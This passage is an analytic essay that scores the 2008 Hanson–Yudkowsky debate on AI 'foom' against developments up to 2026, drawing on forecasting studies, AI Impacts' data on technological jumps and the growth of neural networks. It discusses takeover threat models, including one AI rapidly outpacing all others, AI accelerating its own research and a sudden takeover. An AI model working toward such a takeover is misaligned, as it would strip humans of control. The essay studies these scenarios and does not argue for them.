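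In 22 cases the experts made a prediction that contradicted their own analogies, and only 25% of those predictions were correct. The mechanical rule, applied to the same experts' lists, would have been right 45% of the time. Judging that the present case was different therefore made their predictions less accurate on average, which supports Hanson's suspicion of people who adjust an outside view with their own arguments.

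However, the method depends on having real cases. In a companion study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked students to imagine 100 situations similar to each conflict and estimate how many would end in each way. These students were right 33% of the time, the same as students who simply chose the most likely outcome, so thinking of a case as a member of an imaginary class did not improve accuracy. Hanson's proposal to count how often people have been right about unprecedented events avoids this problem only if someone actually counts real cases.

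Green also had students act out the parties' roles in conflicts and used the outcome as the forecast. These simulations were correct 62% of the time, compared with 45% for structured analogies in the same comparison. Role-play is closer to the inside view, because the forecast comes from running a rough copy of the process. The students could negotiate instead of calculating what negotiators would do, but nobody can act out the behaviour of a mind far more capable than their own.

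### Sudden jumps in technology

Predictions of a fast takeoff raise the question of how often technology advances suddenly. The research group AI Impacts searched historical records for such cases. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measured a jump by how many years early it came. For example, the tallest structures took about seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13, and then the Egyptians built the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser. At the earlier percentage growth rate, reaching that height would have taken another 11,500 years or so. The investigation calls a jump large if it represents at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

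Grace found ten events that caused large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor that worked at far higher temperatures than earlier ones. About 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. But AI Impacts (2015) looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, counted 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. It calculates that the rate would be 8% if only a third of these met AI Impacts' stricter standard.

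Choosing a rate for AI is hard, partly because the right one depends on the question. Each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, so a forecaster interested in the next twenty years might put the chance at 2%. Someone interested in whether a technology ever jumps might start from 32%. Someone asking how a given improvement is likely to arrive would use 14%, the average share of a trend's total progress that came in such jumps. The cases also overlap, since four of the ten events come from three closely related records of how fast people, messages or weapons crossed the Atlantic.

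The size of a jump depends on the growth curve one expects. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if we assume that ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the warships in the record had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that reached infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship size did not keep following the curve, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. Yudkowsky's naive calculation about computer chips produced the same kind of curve, and he was right not to believe that it would reach infinity.

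Some of the jumps have a simple explanation. In 1919 an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but those gains didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, and then they all appeared at once. The same was true of the first intercontinental missiles in 1957. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets improve could have predicted the jump, because a rocket has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent.

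AI might have a threshold of this kind. Systems could get steadily better at parts of AI research while still needing people for the rest, and research could then speed up sharply once the systems no longer needed people. The history of aircraft shows that steady progress in one measure doesn't rule out a jump in another, but it can't show that AI has such a threshold, or where it is. An engineer predicting the missile jump would have used both past data on rockets and a physical reason why range requires speed.

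Grace also noticed that jumps often accompany a lasting change in the rate of progress. In fourteen of the fifteen trends that had a sharp change of rate, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a new growth mode of the kind Hanson described could easily begin with a jump.

The survey covers only two trends in AI, performance at chess and at labelling images, and neither had a substantial jump. Progress in chess programs was so smooth that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. These are the closest cases to advanced AI in the collection, but neither involved programs doing research on their own successors, which Yudkowsky expected to make the difference. Even a jump equal to a century's progress in one measure is far from what he meant by foom, because setting a record, such as for the tallest pyramid,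 doesn't in itself make the builder better at building.

### Neural networks after 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked people who expected neural networks to be intelligent because brains are. By October 2026 all the leading AI systems used neural networks, including chatbots that could write software and prove theorems. We could read his remarks as a failed prediction or as a sound objection to a bad reason for expecting success.

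On the harsher reading, Yudkowsky told people not to expect much from neural networks, the approach that worked. He doubted that neurons were what made brains work so well, though he didn't say that networks could never be intelligent. A reader who followed him in 2008 would have put money and effort elsewhere. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues more broadly that dramatic and apparently overconfident beliefs about technology guided his work at each stage of his career. But it deliberately draws attention to the negative parts of his record, so its examples are not a fair sample.

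On the kinder reading, Yudkowsky was criticizing the argument that neural networks would work because they resemble brains, which could be a bad argument even if its conclusion was true. Researchers had been building neural networks since the 1950s, with modest results for most of that time. The networks that failed resembled brains as much as those that succeeded, so nobody could have used the resemblance to predict which design would work or when. Networks improved mainly because researchers had much more computing power and data, and better ways of training large networks, none of which made the networks more like brains.

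The second reading is fair to Yudkowsky's logic, but it leaves out part of his claim. He also thought AI builders should be able to explain why their designs would think, as the Wright brothers could explain why their plane would fly. Today's developers succeeded even though they mostly can't do this. They understand the training procedure, but they only partly understand how a trained network arrives at its answers.

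Developers' best forecasts came instead from a very close reference class, their own earlier models. They found that a network's errors in predicting text fall along a regular curve as they increase its size, training data and computing power. They could train several small models, draw the curve, and estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it. They had little theory to explain the curve's shape. Yudkowsky would call this extending a pattern without knowing its causes, but the causes stayed similar enough from one model to the next for the pattern to hold.

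The likeness between neural networks and the brain also had some value, as birds did for the inventors of aircraft. Brains showed that some arrangement of simple connected units can be intelligent, which was a reason to keep trying when the early networks disappointed. Yudkowsky would have been right to object if someone in 2008 had been certain that neural networks would lead the field, but if he had talked someone down from a 10% chance to 1%, he would have made their forecast less accurate.

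### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected

Nobody has yet made emulations, the computer copies of human brains that Hanson expected. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster, and concludes that Hanson's position is probably less relevant than it was in 2008. But not all of his arguments for a gradual takeoff depend on emulations. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, revisited some of them in 2018 and added others.

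During the debate Hanson also spoke warmly of Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since 1984. He found it plausible that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Entering facts by hand now looks like a dead end, but he was right that knowledge matters. Current models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and would be much less useful without it. We would therefore score the method he favoured lower than the general idea behind it.

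Yudkowsky expected progress to come from a few important insights into how to design a mind, while Hanson expected a capable system to need many specialised parts. Yudkowsky's forecast has held up better on this point. Developers use much the same basic design for text, computer code and images, and have improved it from one generation to the next largely by making it bigger. But scaling up also made AI expensive, and the leading developers are now companies with vast budgets and data centres, whereas Yudkowsky had thought a small group was more likely to build it than a large industry.

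Hanson expected rivals to keep up with one another. Since 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had the leading model at some point, and none has left the others far behind. This is what we would expect if researchers change jobs and companies copy one another's ideas, as Hanson expected. Progress is not very widely shared, though, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model. A few companies with similar models are less frightening than a monopoly, but Hanson's comparison with farmers and factory owners suggested there would be more competitors.

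| Expectation | Whose | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated brains arrive before other human-level AI | Hanson | Unlikely, since machine learning is far ahead |
| Entering facts by hand is a promising route | Hanson | Wrong so far |
| Rival developers stay close together | Hanson | Right so far, among a few large companies |
| A few insights matter more than many specialised parts | Yudkowsky | Mostly right so far |
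| A small group builds advanced AI | Yudkowsky | Wrong so far |
| One AI pulls far ahead within weeks or hours | Yudkowsky | Has not happened; no date given |
| The economy starts doubling every few months or faster | Hanson | Has not happened; expected within a few centuries |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also addresses whose predictions were better. One reader commented that the post seemed to interpret Hanson's predictions in ways he would not have agreed with. Yudkowsky has claimed that he did better than Hanson. Both men wrote tens of thousands of words, so a scorer can make either one the winner by choosing which statements to treat as central.

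Hanson's expectation of brain emulation came from an inside view of what it would take to scan a brain and run a copy, not from comparison with farming or industry. Yudkowsky's expectation of a small group also came from an inside view, in which AI was a problem that a few brilliant people might solve. Both causal pictures were plausible in 2008, but neither included the possibility that companies would spend billions on training. Hanson's expectation that rivals would stay close together came partly from past transitions, and it has held up well so far.

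This record slightly favours the outside view, but half a dozen predictions are too few to rank two methods. The predictions are also not independent, because one development, the success of large neural networks, settled most of them. Yudkowsky's best result, his preference for a few general ideas, came from an inside view.

### Predictions that remain untested

Yudkowsky predicted that foom would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and leave one AI far more intelligent than anything else around. In the passage that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes, he expected it "at some point in the development of Artificial Intelligence" and thought such an AI could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. Eighteen years without a foom don't refute the forecast, because he tied it to a stage of development rather than a date.

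Gradual, shared progress up to 2026 is some evidence against a fast takeoff, and we can estimate how much. Suppose such progress had a 90% chance if takeoff will be slow and a 60% chance if it will be fast. The likelihood ratio for a fast takeoff is then 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two-thirds. Someone who gave a fast takeoff a 10% chance in 2008 should now give it about 7%, and someone who gave it 1% should give it about 0.7%. These figures are invented, but anyone who thinks the danger starts only when AI can do research by itself has to make the two chances similar, and most of the disagreement survives whichever side the evidence favors.

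Yudkowsky's argument depends most on AI improving AI, and developers have begun to meet that condition. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that build them. But in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report from September 2026, Anthropic did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. The company was judging its own work, and it has reasons both to advertise its models and to reassure the public.

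Faster coding doesn't necessarily make research much faster. If programming takes 40% of a researcher's time and an AI reduces that to nothing, the same work still takes 60% as long, so research goes only about 1.7 times as fast. The remaining time goes to choosing experiments, waiting for computers to run them and interpreting the results. The acceleration in Yudkowsky's argument would require AI to speed up these tasks too, and each improvement to make the next one easier to find. One company did not see a doubling, which suggests that this feedback was still weak there in September 2026. It could grow stronger as AI takes over more of the remaining work, but that work could also prove much harder to automate.

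Hanson's main forecasts are also untested. The world economy still grows by only a few per cent a year, far too slowly to double in months. His claim that the next transition will bring only moderate inequality is about the transition itself, so the present balance between companies can't test it. His estimate of less than 1% for a sudden takeover was about a single hand-coded AI, and nobody expects the leading systems to be built that way any more. A sudden takeover by a trained neural network would fall outside the exact wording of his estimate, though it would clearly count against the argument behind it.

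Some outcomes would settle the dispute about speed. Yudkowsky would be right if one developer's AI went from ordinary to overwhelming in a month while its rivals stood still. Hanson would be right if the economy began to double every few months and dozens of developers grew along with it. But three companies might instead automate their research over two years and leave everyone else behind, which would be too slow and too widely shared for foom, but much faster and more concentrated than the transitions Hanson used for comparison.
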